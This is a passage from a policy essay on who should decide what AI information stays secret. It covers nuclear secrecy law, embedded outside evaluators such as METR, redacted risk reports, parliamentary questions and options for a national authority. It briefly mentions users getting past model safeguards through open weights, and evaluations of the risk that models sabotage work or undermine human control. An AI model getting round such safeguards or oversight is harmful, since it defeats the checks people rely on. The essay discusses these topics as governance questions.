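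China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Such an exemption makes whether to publish the most important decision, and an export office may have no part in it.

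### Could the Atomic Energy Act already apply?

The US Atomic Energy Act may already make some AI models secret. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that the Act could cover models that reveal how to build nuclear weapons.

Their argument begins with Restricted Data, the nuclear information that American law treats as secret from its creation, whoever creates it. Anyone who communicates such data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

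In the *Progressive* case of 1979, the government used this power against an article that drew on public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A language model might likewise combine facts scattered across its training data, so Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability even if every fact was public.

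They distinguish between two kinds of model. If a company runs the model itself and can filter its answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. If anyone can download the weights, users can get past the filters, so the weights might be secret as soon as training stores the information in them.

The Act's definition includes the design of atomic weapons and the production of material for them, so it supports the first half of this argument better than the second. A detailed bomb plan produced by a model would easily fit the definition unless its contents had been declassified. So would a better way to enrich uranium that an AI system invented in a private laboratory.

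Weights are harder to fit into the definition because the file as a whole covers almost everything people write about, and no single number in it concerns bombs. If the government treated the file like a long document with one secret page, it would have to restrict the entire model, including its ability to write letters and debug code, because nobody can reliably remove one subject from a trained model. A court might well hesitate to read a 1954 law that way.

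The Department of Energy's regulations on privately created information are another obstacle, because under them a model would probably not become secret in practice until a senior official decided in writing that it was.

The treatment of intent could also discourage developers from testing for nuclear risks and speaking openly about them. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, the court in *Progressive* inferred the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the article. They suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks could similarly show that it had reason to expect harm. If courts agreed, developers that tested for the danger and discussed it openly would be the most exposed to prosecution.

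State and federal law could also treat the same model output differently. California does not count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if people can find substantially similar information elsewhere, while the *Progressive* ruling restricted a new combination of public facts. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may override state rules on nuclear information. They want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models, because small developers lack the informal contacts of large ones. But they question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

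Even on the broadest reading, the Act covers only nuclear subjects. It would not require secrecy for a training recipe or for the weights of a model that is dangerous only because it can attack computer networks.

### What outside evaluators may see and say

While governments decide what to require, some developers have begun to share their secrets with outsiders they choose. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said it does not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

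Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools like those its own risk assessors use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it has defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

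OpenAI announced similar terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The developers are in the position of a nuclear operator that shares sensitive information with a contractor and controls what the contractor discloses. A nuclear operator would have to follow a regulator's rules when doing this, whereas AI developers write their own. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

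Thieves can also steal sensitive information from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

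### The November report

METR's first major publication under these terms was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing Anthropic employees about 15 times and studying internal data. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

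In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. The public can read these conclusions, but METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

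METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The IAEA's usual compromise of publishing that something exists but withholding the details does not work well in such cases.

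Private access still revealed uncertainty that the public could not have found alone. In August, Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

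The difference matters because Anthropic had tied an early warning threshold to the pace of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A rival might learn from the private estimate that automating research is worthwhile, but would learn nothing about how to do it, so the safety argument for leaving out that uncertainty looks weak.

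### Who checks a redaction?

In an earlier case in March, METR (2026) itself read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the company's reasons. This is a useful check, but METR can only object to a redaction and cannot reverse it if Anthropic insists.

SB 53 is another partial check. When a developer redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as secrecy permits. It must also keep the original for five years, which would help an investigator who later asked for it. But no official has to review the redactions when the developer makes them, and the rule probably does not cover reports that an evaluator publishes.

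On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that listed the gaps in British law, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

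Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises AI. The IAEA makes the same distinction between sharing information and disclosing it. It is fair to ask whether MPs meet the need-to-know test, since the committee would have to protect the report from foreign spies as well as rival companies. Anthropic could address that concern by letting a few vetted members or advisers read a copy in a supervised room.

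White said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. An independent reviewer would first separate the passages that could help someone harm the public from those that would only help competitors catch up with Anthropic, which now makes that distinction itself.

Critics doubt that evaluators can take on the reviewer's role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, and points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. METR's willingness to criticise the August report counts in its favour, but doesn't show what would happen after a much more damaging finding.

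Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a fully independent evaluator would have to rely heavily on judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. A bank examiner, by contrast, can compare a bank's accounts with agreed rules. If the evidence behind an evaluator's judgement is secret, other researchers can neither correct the judgement nor use the evidence to develop better methods.

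### Leaving the decision to companies

Developers understand their own research better than anyone else and can quickly decide what to keep secret. If rivals will rediscover a training method within weeks, an official who needs months to classify it will act too late to protect it. Leaving these decisions to companies also limits the government's power over what scientists may publish.

But a developer can gain from describing a commercial secret as dangerous, because that helps it avoid scrutiny. It can also gain from spending too little on protecting a secret that is dangerous, because other people would bear most of the harm if it were stolen. Its promises are also easy to change, as Anthropic showed when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Because each company sets its own rules, one may tightly restrict a discovery that another lets circulate freely.

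### Agreeing guidance between countries

Shared guidance would address differences between countries, which no national law can do alone. Governments could agree on what each level of secrecy means, how to protect one another's information and when to report a theft. The Dutch did not promptly warn Britain and West Germany about Khan, which is a good argument for agreeing on when to report thefts.

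Britain's prime minister has called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to a government answer in the UK Parliament. The answer does not mention rules on secrecy, but standards for testing models could give states some of the common terms that such rules would need.

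The IAEA's experience suggests that governments would be slow to agree on guidance for AI and would word it loosely. The revision of the 2015 guide has taken years, and Rosatom objected to some of the advice even though it isn't binding. Agreement on AI would be harder, because the governments writing the guidance would include those most interested in stealing one another's models. Guidance also has no effect in a country until someone there enforces it.

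### Giving the decision to a national authority

A national authority could set one scale of harm for every developer, which is the main thing AI classification lacks. It could use government intelligence about foreign hackers, which companies do not have, compare incidents across the industry, and compel a developer to show it the evidence behind a redaction. Voters and courts would have some control over it, whereas they have very little over a company's security team.

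However, governments' armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use AI, so an authority might classify information to keep an advantage or to hide its own mistakes. American nuclear secrecy and the Dutch report on Khan show how long such information can stay hidden. If an authority let only a few officials and executives know what the best models could do, it would add to the concentration of power that Kokotajlo warns about.

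It could also misjudge the danger. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline after a US government order (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). Officials cited the risk that users would get around the models' safeguards, a risk Anthropic considered minimal. The order restricted a product and did not classify any information, but the same disagreement would arise over what to keep secret. Without a published scale of harm, outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

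A national authority is still the best of the three choices, if its powers are narrow. It could define levels of harm and leave developers to classify their own documents, as nuclear operators do. It could require developers to report promptly when someone steals weights or a classified training recipe, and employ a few vetted reviewers to read what companies redact from safety reports. Its secrecy orders should expire after a year or two unless officials justify them again, because most AI secrets lose their value much faster than a centrifuge design does. Developers and outside researchers should be able to appeal its decisions in court, and it should not be able to classify the fact that a model is dangerous.
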